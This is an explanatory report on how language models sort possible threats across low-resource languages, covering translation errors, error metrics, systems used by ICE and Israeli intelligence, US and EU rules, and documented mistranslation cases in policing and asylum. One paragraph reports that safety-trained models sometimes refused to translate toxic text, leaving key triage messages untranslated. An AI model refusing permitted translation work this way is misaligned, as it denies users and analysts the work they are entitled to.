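# Reliability of language models for security triage in low-resource languages

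## How language models sort possible threats, and where language enters

Security triage means sorting a large stream of messages, tips or records to decide which ones an analyst should examine first as possible threats. Police forces, immigration authorities and intelligence agencies now give part of this work to large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text. These models can translate a message, summarize it in a line or two, categorize it or score it. Much of the material is in languages the analysts do not read. The models handle some of those languages well and others badly, depending largely on how much text in each language they were trained on. Their mistakes can put a harmless speaker under suspicion or leave a real threat at the bottom of the queue.

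Efforts to let English speakers sort foreign-language material predate today's chatbots. Until 2021, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a programme called MATERIAL to search speech and text in languages such as Somali, Pashto and Kazakh with English queries. IARPA's *Machine Translation for English Retrieval of Information in Any Language (MATERIAL)* gives the goal as "monolingual triage of multilingual datasets". A later fact sheet, IARPA's *MATERIAL* (2022), describes the same aim as providing usable intelligence to analysts "regardless of their language expertise". MATERIAL looked for documents on a topic, not for threats, but its teams published their designs, so it is a good guide to how the parts of a triage chain fit together.

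### One message, from collection to action

In an invented example, a man sends his cousin a voice note in spoken Palestinian Arabic: *bukra bil-'urs rah nwalli'ha*. He means roughly "tomorrow at the wedding we'll get the party going", but the verb literally means "to set alight".

At collection, the agency's systems store the audio with its sender, recipient and time. Language already matters if the agency collects by keyword, since a list of words in standard spelling will miss the spellings people use in chat. Collection can also separate the note from earlier messages about the hall and the band, and no later step can recover them.

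Language identification software labels an audio message with the language it detects. The label determines which software handles the message from then on. A wrong label sends it to a speech recogniser for another language. A label that is too broad, such as "Arabic", may send it to a recogniser trained on news broadcasts in the standard language. McKeown, Hirschberg and colleagues (2021), in *System for Cross-Language Information Processing, Translation and Summarization (SCRIPTS)*, describe a full MATERIAL chain for nine languages. They had to develop new identification methods to filter even the language data that IARPA supplied.

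Errors can enter when a recogniser transcribes the audio. In Arabic script the words for wedding (عرس) and guards (حرس) differ by one letter, and a recogniser that mistakes the first for the second gives the translator a sentence about setting something alight "at the guards" instead of "at the wedding". Recognisers can also hallucinate, producing content with no basis in the audio. An ordinary transcript keeps only the recogniser's top guess at each point. *Beyond Ranked Lists* (Agarwal, Barry and colleagues, 2025), by a team that also took part in MATERIAL, starts from the premise that transcriptions are never perfect. The team's system therefore kept a list of alternative words for each point in the recording, with a probability for each word, so that a search could still find the right one.

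The next step translates the transcript into English. *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (Mazumder, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors that models make at this point. Some are easy to spot, such as text left in the original script. Others swap one person or place for another, take a local term literally, or invent content. For triage, the worst kind is probably what the paper calls event distortion, in which the people and things stay the same but the action, a negation, a condition or a quantity changes. For example, "we will bring it" might become "we won't bring it". Event distortion appeared in about 8% to 19% of translations by three models that are small or dated by the standards of late 2026.

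The classifier or summariser then takes the English and returns a category, a score or a short summary. For instance, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses a model to summarise each web tip in English, whatever its original language, according to *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* (2025), an entry in the Department of Homeland Security's list of its AI uses. The combination of fire and guards will give the voice note a high score. A summary may also omit details that would have cleared the speaker. MATERIAL's summaries were partial by design. Under NIST's *Option Period 2 Evaluation Plan for the IARPA MATERIAL Program* (2021), the US standards agency's rules for testing the systems, a summary had to show why a document matched the query and was not meant to cover the whole document.

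Ranking orders the messages into a queue by score. The wedding note's inflated score puts it ahead of other messages, which an analyst may then not have time to read. A score that is too low is harder to catch. If a mistranslation makes a real threat sound harmless, nobody opens the message or learns of the mistake.

The analyst sees the queue entry and either dismisses it or passes it on. This step can correct earlier errors or add new ones. In NIST's scoring, a human judge reading the English summary removed a false alarm by rejecting a wrongly retrieved document, but rejecting a correct one counted as a new miss. The source-language check is a safeguard at this step, in which someone competent in the language and dialect reviews the original before anyone acts on the flag. *Cross-language Information Retrieval* (2021), a survey of the field, similarly describes searching foreign speech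 as a triage step that picks out recordings for expert speakers of the language to spend time on.

In the last step, an officer acts on an English sentence about fire and guards. The officer may make a phone call, refuse a visa, carry out a search, make an arrest, or do nothing. Unless somebody goes back to the recording, the file won't mention the wedding.

### Translating first, or judging the original

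The wedding note went through a translate-first chain, in which a model classifies an English translation of the message. The alternative is direct classification, in which a model classifies the message in its original language. That model may be a general one or a guard model, which developers train to label text as safe or unsafe. Translating first lets an agency use English classifiers, which have had by far the most training examples, but it adds a step that can go wrong and loses some information, such as tone and formality. Direct classification keeps that information, but its accuracy is limited by how well the model handles the language.

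*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, compared translating text before classifying it with classifying it in the original language. It tested both methods on toxic language, meaning insults, abuse and hate, and measured AUC, the chance that a system scores a random harmful message above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Translating first scored higher in 13 of 16 languages when the rival classifier had not trained on similar data, but in only three of seven when it had. Translation helped more in languages with more text and better translation systems, so it helped least in low-resource languages, where an agency would most need it. Models with safety training also sometimes refused to translate toxic text, which in triage would leave the most important messages untranslated.

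Other studies report mixed results for translation. *No One Fits All* (2026) trained a program to choose the better method for each question. For low-resource languages it tended to choose translation, although accuracy in those languages stayed lower. That study used exam-style questions, which probably survive translation better than slang and slurs do. In tests of checking claims against evidence, *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) found that translating Romanian into English raised one model's accuracy from 18% to 51%, still far from the 80% it reached on original English. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026) found that wider use of translation corrected some misunderstandings but made some correct answers wrong, especially in low-resource languages.

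An agency can use the original text and a translation together. Mazumder and colleagues gave the last stage of a translation chain both the original question and the English, and on open-ended questions most of the benefit came from the original. Agarwal and colleagues argue that a single translation usually cannot capture words with several meanings, and they ran several translation systems side by side. A second translation of *nwalli'ha* might have given the meaning related to a party.

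### Why a fluent summary hides a misreading

Someone who reads only the English translation can judge whether it is well written and makes sense, but not whether it matches the source. "Tomorrow at the guards we will set it on fire" is at least odd enough to make a reader pause. A language model asked for a summary will rewrite it as "The speaker plans to set fire to a guard post tomorrow", which removes the only clue that the translation may be wrong.

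Clumsy wording used to be a rough warning of a bad translation. In the pilot study *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), users reacted more strongly to bad English than to wrong meaning. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* that current models write so smoothly that fluency may no longer separate good translations from bad ones.

Showing the original next to the translation does not solve this. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, showed 452 museum visitors short Spanish messages with English translations, some of them wrong. Visitors who knew no Spanish did not notice any of the kinds of error. In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, people who saw source and translation side by side rated the more faithful version higher when the source was simple, but not reliably when it was difficult. Neither group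 consisted of trained analysts, who may well be more suspicious, but a suspicious analyst who cannot read Arabic still would not know what the original meant.

### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language is a language, dialect or written form with little digital text or labelled data for training and testing models. Labelled data are examples to which people have attached the right answer, such as "threat" or "harmless". *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 research papers, found no agreed definition, but lack of data was the most common criterion. A language with many speakers can still be low-resource, and the papers applied the term to Quechua, which millions of people speak. *A Survey on Recent Approaches for Natural Language Processing in Low-Resource Scenarios* (2020) describes a spectrum that shifts with the task and has no fixed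 cut-off. For example, researchers have used "low-resource" for a couple of thousand labelled words in grammar tagging and for 350,000 labelled examples in text generation.

FineWeb-2, a widely used collection of web pages for training models, contains more than 4 billion documents in languages other than English. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found that 13.3% of these are in Russian, about 7% are in French, and less than 0.5% are in African languages, of which there are over 2,000. Some African languages are mainly spoken. *Cross-lingual Matryoshka Representation Learning across Speech and Text* (2026) gives the example of Wolof, in Senegal. Because these languages are written less, there is little text for training, and more of the messages in them have to be transcribed.

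The amount of data available can also vary between forms of the same language. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open language model, lists 57.8 million FineWeb-2 documents for Arabic, but that entry is for Standard Arabic, the language of news and official writing. Palestinians speak a Levantine dialect with its own vocabulary and grammar and no standard spelling. Researchers can overlook this difference. *Translate, then Detect* tested Arabic on Levantine tweets but used the Standard Arabic count to measure how well resourced the language was.

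Text alone is not enough either. Azime and colleagues put Moroccan Arabic in the third of their four groups for readiness for AI safety work, although it has more FineWeb-2 content than any other African language they compared. They also based the groups on translation quality, number of speakers and national AI policy.

Script can have the same effect as dialect. Hindi is written in Devanagari, but many people type it in Latin letters, with spellings that vary between writers. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, checked romanised Hindi against a list of offensive Hindi words in Devanagari, and the list flagged nothing, hateful or harmless. A language model relies less on exact spelling than a word list does, but it has been trained on less text of this kind.

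Resources built for a single language fit mixed-language messages poorly. Only 5.5% of the papers reviewed in *Charting the Landscape of African NLP* (2025) focused on mixed-language text, although African speakers often mix languages. Some test builders have begun to treat each form of a language separately. *BanglaShield* (2026) covers Bangla in its own script, in Latin letters and mixed with other languages, and *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026) does something similar for Arabic dialects.

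### Counting the errors

Suppose a system sorts 100 messages, of which 10 are real threats. A flag is its decision to mark a message for attention.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless messages | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all messages that are real threats, here 10 in 100, or 10%. The miss rate is the share of real threats that the system fails to flag, here 2 in 10, or 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, here 18 in 90, also 20%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are real threats, here 8 in 26, or 31%. A harmless sender cares most about the false alarm rate. An analyst deciding how much to trust a flag needs the precision, which falls as threats become rarer even if the system stays the same.

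The threshold is the score above which the system flags a message. Raising it might leave only 5 threats and 5 harmless messages flagged. Precision would then rise to 50% and the false alarm rate would fall to about 6%, but the system would miss half the threats. NIST describes the threshold as a dial for the user to turn. For its own tests, it used a fixed weighting of the two errors, scoring a system as 1 minus the miss rate minus 40 times the false alarm rate. The system in the table would score −7.2, while one that flagged nothing would score 0. The heavy penalty for false alarms makes more sense given how scarce the targets were. *Cross-language Sentence Selection via Data Augmentation and Rationale Training* (2021) reports that in one MATERIAL test collection, an average of 0.13% of documents were relevant to a query.

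The same threshold can also produce very different results in two languages. Sabadin and colleagues ran a toxicity classifier on harmless sentences that resembled hate speech, and its typical score was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the typical Portuguese sentence but not the typical French one.

To fill in such a table for a real deployment, an evaluator needs messages in the right language that someone has already verified as real threats or not. No public study appears to have done this for threats in low-resource languages. Most researchers test translation, or the detection of hate speech and toxic language. These tasks differ from detecting threats, because a serious threat can be polite and two cousins can joke about setting a wedding on fire. Sabadin and colleagues know of no public test set in any language that pairs harmful messages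 with harmless ones that use the same words, even for grooming, coercion and scams, which are closer to threats than insults are. The available studies can show which steps of a chain tend to fail and in which languages they fail more, but an agency won't know its own false alarm and miss rates until someone measures them on the kind of messages it handles.

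## Official records and press reports on systems in use

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports people who are in the country illegally, has used a language model to process tips from the public since 2 May 2025. The system's entry in the yearly AI inventory of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, is less than a page long, but few public records give as much detail about how an agency uses a model to sort possible threats across languages.

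### The ICE tip line

People send tips to ICE through an online form. The tip line takes reports of suspected crimes, including terrorism, gang involvement and sex trafficking, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS revamps ICE tip line*. For each tip, a commercial language model in software that ICE bought from the data company Palantir writes a short English summary, which DHS calls a BLUF ("bottom line up front"), and recommends a case category from a fixed list. Analysts see the summary before they read the details. If the tip is in another language, they can click a button to translate the full description into English.

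Because the click is optional, an analyst could dismiss a tip or pass it on after reading only the model's summary. An analyst who does click gets a second machine output. If both outputs come from the same model, or from two models trained on similar text, they may well contain the same mistake, and the analyst will take their agreement as confirmation.

The category matters too. DHS expects it to help staff find tips in urgent categories sooner, so in practice it works as a ranking.

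According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, analysts then search DHS, police and immigration databases and refer leads to other DHS offices for investigation or enforcement. A tip is usually about someone other than the person who submits it, unlike the wedding example, in which the speaker came under suspicion for his own words. A mistranslation can turn a vague complaint into a serious accusation against a person who has never seen the tip and can't correct it.

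ICE has access to people who could check text in the source language. An ICE fact sheet (2025) lists 135 languages, some of them indigenous, in which the agency's deportation branch could get help from contractors in the 2024 fiscal year. The tip line belongs to a different branch, Homeland Security Investigations, and DHS's entry does not mention a source-language check.

Other DHS tools also translate text, including a social media search tool at Customs and Border Protection (CBP). According to the inventory description quoted in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026), the tool detects and translates text and gives analysts possible matches to review by hand. Analysts use it to find a person's other accounts, phone numbers and email addresses, which they compare with government records to look for "additional derogatory information".

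ICE staff also use a tool to translate live conversations during immigration interviews. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the tool had been in use since June 2025, although the public inventory still listed it as "pre-deployment" until July 2026. Public inventories may therefore describe a system as unfinished when an agency is already using it.

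### Unit 8200's models for spoken Arabic

Most public evidence on the Israeli army's use of language models comes from journalists. *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian published in March 2025, described the models of Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit. The unit already used several smaller models to transcribe spoken Arabic, translate it into Hebrew, classify it and search it for keywords. Two sources said these models help the army find Palestinians who express anger at the occupation or a desire to attack soldiers or settlers. Another source described a model that picks out people whose words suggest "troublemaking".

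Those are very broad criteria. Far more people are angry than are planning an attack, so if the army treated flags for anger as warnings of violence, most would be false alarms, even if the model recognised anger perfectly.

The same tools now let commanders read intercepted conversations in Hebrew and choose suspects for arrest without knowing Arabic or going through the unit's language centres. This removes a step at which an Arabic speaker might have noticed a mistake. Sources also told +972 Magazine that a vague suspicion is often enough for administrative detention, which means six months in prison, renewable, without charge or trial. The evidence stays secret, so a detainee has little chance to challenge a translation. Without a trial, the army also rarely gets a verdict that would show whether a flag was right.

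The unit trained the larger model to handle spoken Arabic dialects. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's lead, told a conference in Tel Aviv that existing models could process only standard Arabic. People rarely post transcripts of their phone calls online, so the unit used its own transcripts. According to one source, the training data contained about 100 billion words of Arabic, some of which came from surveillance of Palestinians. Another source said that even a call asking somebody to come outside was "gold" for training the model.

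Training on so much everyday speech would probably help a model understand dialect. It might learn, for instance, that "setting a wedding alight" means having a good time. But the data is mostly unlabelled conversation, so the model could understand Palestinian Arabic well and still be bad at recognising threats. The investigation contains no test of either ability.

The existence of the large model is well supported, since three Israeli security sources confirmed it and Sayedoff had spoken about it in public. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the army had deployed it. The accounts of how the smaller models lead to arrests come from anonymous sources. The army did not answer specific questions, but said that any use of technology goes through "a rigorous process led by professionals" to make intelligence as accurate as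 possible.

It gave no figures to support this. The only error rate in the article, 10%, is for Lavender, a targeting programme that marked people as suspected militants based on their characteristics. That rate doesn't measure how often the language models misread Arabic.

### Visa applicants, asylum seekers and chatbot users

The United States requires many visa applicants to set all their social media profiles to public so that officials can view them. On 1 October 2026 the State Department extended this requirement to foreign journalists and some professionals from Canada and Mexico, according to IANS's *US expands social media checks for visas* (2026). It already covered students, exchange visitors, skilled workers on H-1B visas and several other groups. The expansion had become known in August through an internal memo, whose details the State Department declined to confirm, according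 to Lewis's Reuters report, *US to vet social media of foreign journalists applying for visas* (2026).

The policy gives officials a lot of text in many languages. IANS, an Indian news agency, notes that Indians use several of these visas heavily. Their posts will include romanised and mixed-language writing, for which models have had relatively little training text. An officer who can't read a post needs a translation. CBP already uses an AI tool to translate social media, but this doesn't prove that visa officers do the same. The rule about privacy settings covers what officials may look at and doesn't specify the software used to sort it.

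Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) has used dialect recognition software in asylum cases since 2017. The software estimates an applicant's dialect from a recording of them speaking for a couple of minutes, and caseworkers treat the result as a clue to where the applicant comes from. This is language identification, not threat detection, but a result that contradicts a truthful applicant's story can make them appear to be lying.

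The German case stands out because the government has given error rates. It told members of parliament that the software was wrong about 20% of the time at first, and by the end of 2018 it put the figure at about 15%. Errors probably don't fall evenly on all applicants, because neighbouring dialects are easier to confuse than distant ones. If they did, 150 of every 1,000 truthful applicants would get a wrong result at the later rate. Confusing two dialects of the same country also does much less harm than placing an applicant in the wrong country, and a single overall rate doesn't distinguish between these mistakes.

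AI companies also sort messages for threats. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced in August 2025 that it sends conversations in which users appear to be planning to harm others to a small team of human reviewers. The reviewers may refer a case to the police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm. The company completes this triage before any public agency is involved. Police who receive a referral don't know how many similar conversations the company's software flagged or missed. Reviewers would need a translation to judge a conversation in a language they don't read.

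### The US test: is the model a "principal basis" for a decision?

The main US rules for federal agencies' use of AI are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memo of 3 April 2025 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House. Its strictest requirements apply only to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has legal force or a significant effect on, for example, a person's civil liberties, privacy or safety.

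An agency that runs a high-impact system must test it before deployment, assess its likely effects and have someone who did not work on it review that assessment. The agency must also monitor the system, train the staff who use it, keep it under human oversight and, where appropriate, give affected people a timely human review and an appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system.

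The memo exempts small, short pilots, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a duty in writing. The memo doesn't cover national security systems, and its high-impact duties don't apply to the intelligence agencies.

OMB also lists purposes for which it presumes AI to be high-impact when the output is a principal basis for a decision. The list includes social media monitoring and the identification of suspects by law enforcement, risk assessments of foreigners who want to enter or stay in the country, and translation in an interaction that directly informs an agency's decision. An agency can decide that a particular listed use does not meet the definition, but an official has to put this in writing.

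DHS labels the tip system "not high-impact". It did not use the middle label, "presumed high-impact but determined not", which according to the inventory's *Glossary* is for uses that fall into one of the listed categories but don't meet the definition of high-impact. The department can argue that the model only prepares a tip for an analyst, who reviews it, searches the databases and decides what to do. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that DHS made this kind of argument for most of the uses it gave the middle label.

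That argument is stronger for tips at the top of the queue than for those at the bottom. If the model puts a real warning in a minor category and nobody reviews it in time, no analyst has decided anything about it, and the closest thing to a decision is the model's category. Under OMB's memo, human oversight also doesn't by itself keep a use out of the high-impact class.

Experts have criticised the definition more generally. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution calls it "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, argues that it is hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis for a decision when a human and a machine work together. Friedler thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision process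 at all. The tip system would clearly meet that test.

According to Just Security, a law and policy site, DHS previously judged that ICE's live translation tool did not affect people's rights, seemingly in part because staff would not rely on it alone for vital material. DHS now lists the tool as high-impact. The live translation tool and the tip system may have different labels because an interview is closer to a decision about a person than a tip is. But a mistranslated tip can lead ICE to look for someone.

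The label also determines how much agencies must report publicly. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires them to report on testing, monitoring and appeals only for deployed systems that they class as high-impact. Of the 238 uses in DHS's January 2026 inventory, Hendrix counted 55 as high-impact, 134 as not high-impact and 49 with the middle label. In July, CBP moved an identity-checking app from high-impact to the middle label without explanation and deleted what it had reported about the app's risks. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that "the file gets thinner" when DHS lowers its view of a system's risk.

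None of the US duties requires separate results for each language. The closest is the duty to test in a way that reflects "expected real-world outcomes". If a tip line receives tips in several languages, a conscientious tester would test in all of them, but an agency could test only in English and argue that it had complied. Impact assessments must cover whether the data suit the purpose and, where applicable, what information they contain about groups protected by anti-discrimination law. National origin is a protected category and is often linked to language, but the memo doesn't make that connection.

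An agency could test a commercial model in each language even if it can't inspect the model's workings. OMB tells agencies in that position to query the system and study the outputs. ICE could do this with a few hundred old tips in each language if it had speakers to check the results.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, lists high-risk uses of AI. In policing, these include judging the reliability of evidence and profiling people during criminal investigations. In migration, they include assessing whether someone seeking entry poses a security risk and helping officials examine visa and asylum applications. Germany's dialect software probably belongs in that last group.

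A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk class if it only carries out a narrow or preparatory task and does not profile people. The act's preamble lists the translation of initial documents as an example of preparatory work. If a system translates text before classifying it, the classifier could therefore be high-risk and have to meet accuracy requirements, while the translator that produces its input might not. In the US, by contrast, OMB presumes that translation is high-impact when it directly informs a decision.

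The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to state each system's accuracy in its instructions and, "where appropriate", to describe how it performs for the particular groups of people on whom an agency will use it. This comes closer to a duty to report results by language than anything in the US memo. A regulator could reasonably count speakers of Tigrinya or Levantine Arabic as such a group, but the act doesn't mention language here, and people could disagree about when such a description is appropriate. The instructions go to the agency that uses the system, not to the public. Police and migration authorities register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see.

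These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers moved that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The original text gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring high-risk systems they already used into compliance. The act does not cover systems that a government uses only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not apply to a European equivalent of Unit 8200.

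### What the records leave out

These records describe fairly well what a system is for, how it works in outline, who sold it and which legal category it falls into, but they don't give false alarm rates or miss rates for any language. In the United States, one reason is that OMB's 2025 form has no fields for error rates or for the languages a system handles. It does have fields for the problem the system should solve, its expected benefits, its outputs and its vendor.

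The form asks agencies to describe any data they used to train or evaluate a model. For the tip system, DHS says that the model's providers trained it on public data and that ICE did no further training. DHS does not describe any evaluation data. ICE may have tested the system in Spanish, Haitian Creole or Amharic without reporting it, or it may not have tested the system at all.

Even where agencies must report on safeguards, most have left the fields blank. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* rebuilt OMB's combined file for 2025 and counted the answers for all 445 high-impact federal systems.

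| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

AI Analytics stresses that a blank doesn't mean an agency skipped the work. Some blanks are legitimate, because agencies must answer these questions only for fully deployed systems. Nearly half of the 445 systems belong to the Department of Veterans Affairs, so the table is not mainly about policing. The table may also be out of date for DHS, which filled in most of its missing answers in July 2026, three months after the deadline. But those answers are mostly choices from a menu, and an agency that picks "yes" for testing doesn't have to publish the result.

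Agencies leave some systems out of their inventories or report them late. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) recounts an inspector general's finding that DHS at first left out 66 uses it should have reported, including ICE's facial recognition. The Department of Justice withheld some details from the 2024 edition of its *AI Inventory* because they were sensitive for law enforcement. This is understandable, since a published keyword list or threshold would help people avoid detection. An error rate for Somali or Pashto would reveal much less, although someone planning an attack might choose the language with the highest miss rate.

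The largest gap in the public record is that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which probably do the most triage of foreign-language messages, don't have to publish an inventory. According to +972 Magazine, the CIA has built a tool similar to ChatGPT to analyse openly available information, and British intelligence agencies are developing their own language models. Outsiders usually learn about a translation error in systems like these only when a case goes wrong in public.

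## Documented translation failures in intelligence, policing, asylum and court cases

Newspapers, courts and aid groups have documented a small number of cases in which a wrong translation helped keep someone in jail, caused an asylum claim to fail or nearly put people on a list of military targets. In several cases the original words are public, so anyone who knows the language can work out what the mistake was and how far it got before someone caught it.

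### Intelligence and policing

In June 2003, US forces found an address book at what they called a terrorist camp in the western Iraqi desert. One page gave the name and former address of Yassin Aref, a refugee from Iraqi Kurdistan who led a small mosque in Albany, New York. A short line in Arabic script appeared below the address. In a human error that long predates language models, the Defense Department took the line for Arabic and translated it as "Commander Yasin". It was Kurdish, which Iraqi Kurds write in a version of the same script, and the word before the name meant "brother". Kurdish speakers use it as a courtesy, much as English speakers use "Mr".

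The department's message about the find described Aref's entry as "of high interest". An American address found there would have attracted attention anyway, but a commander at that address is much more alarming than an acquaintance.

The FBI arrested Aref in August 2004 after a sting in which an informant posed as an arms dealer. A magistrate judge cited the address book when he refused bail. The New York Sun's *Mistranslation in Terror Case Brings a Review* quotes a defence lawyer as saying that the government had also used the address book before the grand jury, for search warrants and in two press conferences. The mistake came to light because Aref's lawyer challenged the evidence and the judge ordered prosecutors to produce it. FBI translators recognised the Kurdish when they looked at a copy of the page. They also changed the translation of a note beside the address from "long distance"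 to "important", which if anything sounds worse for Aref.

Prosecutors dropped the "commander" claim, but the local US attorney insisted that the correction didn't change the case, because the charges rested on what Aref and his co-defendant did during the sting. CBS News' *Error In Albany 'Terror' Case* reports that he also said the authorities were not yet sure which translation was right. The judge released both men on bail later that month. A jury convicted them in 2006, and each received a 15-year sentence. The mistranslation helped keep Aref in jail until someone read the page in the right language, but it doesn't explain the conviction.

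A mistranslated Facebook post led to the arrest of a Palestinian construction worker in the West Bank in 2017. He had posted a photo of himself beside a bulldozer with the one-word caption *ysabbihhum* (يصبحهم), short for a colloquial blessing that means roughly "may God give them a good morning". Facebook's automatic translation gave "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English.

Israeli police relied on that translation alone, and no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest, according to Magid (2017), in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*. The photo showed a bulldozer, which the officers took as support for the translation because attackers had used such vehicles before. They arrested the man on suspicion of incitement, realised their mistake while questioning him, and let him go.

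Readers of *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, suggested several causes of the mistranslation. The software may have swapped one letter, which gives the word for "slaughter them" (يذبحهم), or dropped one, which gives a word that can mean "hurt them" (يصبهم). Or it may have read the word correctly and picked a rare dictionary meaning, "to attack in the morning". These explanations conflict, and outsiders can't test them without access to the software. One reader pointed out that the greeting is more common in speech than in formal Arabic, so the software may have seen few examples of it.

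Another reader typed the word into Google's translator and got "Become them". That is also wrong, but a police officer who compared the two results would have known that at least one program had failed.

In February 2025, the Associated Press reported two near misses described by an Israeli intelligence officer who had worked with the army's targeting systems. In one, the army's software gave the wrong Hebrew translation for an Arabic word that can mean either "payment" or the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade. The person checking the translation missed the mistake at first, but the officer happened to be there and caught it. He said the error could have added people who were talking about payments to target lists.

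Unlike the police in 2017, the army had a review process. It told the Associated Press that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated call that it uses to identify a target. But a fluent Arabic speaker can still miss this kind of error, especially if they mainly read the Hebrew, because a sentence about a grenade launcher is plausible in a war. Listening to the original recording takes an extra step in the army's system, and the report does not say whether the reviewer took it.

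The second near miss involved a spreadsheet with the Arabic title "finals", which the officer found in several people's profiles. It was an exam list naming at least 1,000 high school students in one part of Gaza, and the system had treated the students as potential militants. According to the officer, the list was the only incriminating item in the files, and he caught this mistake as well. The Associated Press calls it a misidentification. The translation may have been correct, since "finals" is ambiguous in English too and someone had to open the file to see that it came from a school.

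The same officer said he had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew, but the report doesn't describe their consequences. Other sources said such consequences are hard to trace because analysts combine AI output with so much other intelligence that they can rarely tell which part caused an error. The army says its AI tools make intelligence more accurate and that analysts examine each target independently. The analysts probably have less time for this than before. Tal Mimran, a former legal officer in the army reserves, said a team of up to 20 people used to take a day or more to review and approve one airstrike, and that the army now approves hundreds a week.

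The only source for both near misses is one anonymous officer. The accounts are still unusually informative because they describe mistakes that someone inside the system caught.

### Asylum claims

Asylum applicants usually have to tell their story more than once, in interviews and in writing, and officials compare the versions, so a small change in translation can look like a lie.

A Pashto-speaking refugee told US officials in her first interviews that she had gone through an event alone, but a translation tool changed "I" to "we" in her written statement. A judge rejected her claim because of the discrepancy. Uma Mirkhail, a translator with the Respond Crisis Translation network, found the changed pronouns when she reviewed the documents in 2020, according to Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023).

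Other publications have retold this story with different details. In PBS News Hour's *Translation technology jeopardizes Afghan asylum-seekers* (2023), an unnamed translator describes what seems to be the same case but gives the language as Dari, Afghanistan's other main language. Dari would make the mix-up easier to understand, because in everyday speech "I" is *ma* and "we" is *mā*. The AI Incident Database's entry, *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims*, lists US Citizenship and Immigration Services, the agency that handles many asylum applications, as the alleged user of the tool, but its only source, the Rest of World report, doesn't identify who ran the translation. An undated commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, also mentions the case, so a count of articles would probably include the same woman four times.

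A rule for government offices could have prevented the error only if a government office used the tool. If a lawyer or volunteer used it while helping her apply, the judge would have had no reason to suspect that a machine was involved.

In another case, a woman seeking asylum described abuse by *mi jefe*, which means "my boss" but in colloquial Spanish can also mean "my dad". A translation program chose the literal meaning, and US authorities at first denied her claim. The error turned abuse within a family into abuse at work, which can call for different evidence and a different legal argument. Human translators from the Respond Crisis Translation network later won the case, according to its *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions*. Ariel Koren, who founded the network, says in Futurism's *Language Barrier* that the government often uses small language technicalities to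 justify deporting people.

Spanish is among the best-supported languages for machine translation, so this failure had little to do with a general shortage of text. The program had to recognise a family word in informal speech, which is even harder in languages where most available text is formal.

Carlos (a pseudonym), a Brazilian who had fled gang activity, could not read and spoke only Portuguese. While in immigration detention in California, he dictated his asylum application into a translation app on a tablet and had no way to check the result. The form that went to the court had the wrong names for his city and state and had sentences back to front, according to Samara Zuza, a translator who later worked with him. Zuza told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that she thinks these errors led officials to reject the first attempts to get him released. Carlos spent six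 months in detention and got out in May 2020, after he and Zuza had started working together.

Context also published the best-known figure on the subject. Koren said one of the network's translators had estimated that 40% of the Afghan asylum cases he had worked on had run into problems because of machine translation. This is one person's estimate, reported secondhand, and it covers cases that reached a group people turn to when a translation has gone wrong. "Problems" could also mean anything from a misspelt name to a wrongful denial.

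Rest of World reports a similar figure, but it is a prediction about decisions rather than a count of past problems. Muhammed Yaseen, who works on Respond's Afghan team, expected at least 40% of decisions on Afghan asylum applications to be wrong if people relied on machines. The two figures may come from the same translator, and neither is an error rate for any translation system.

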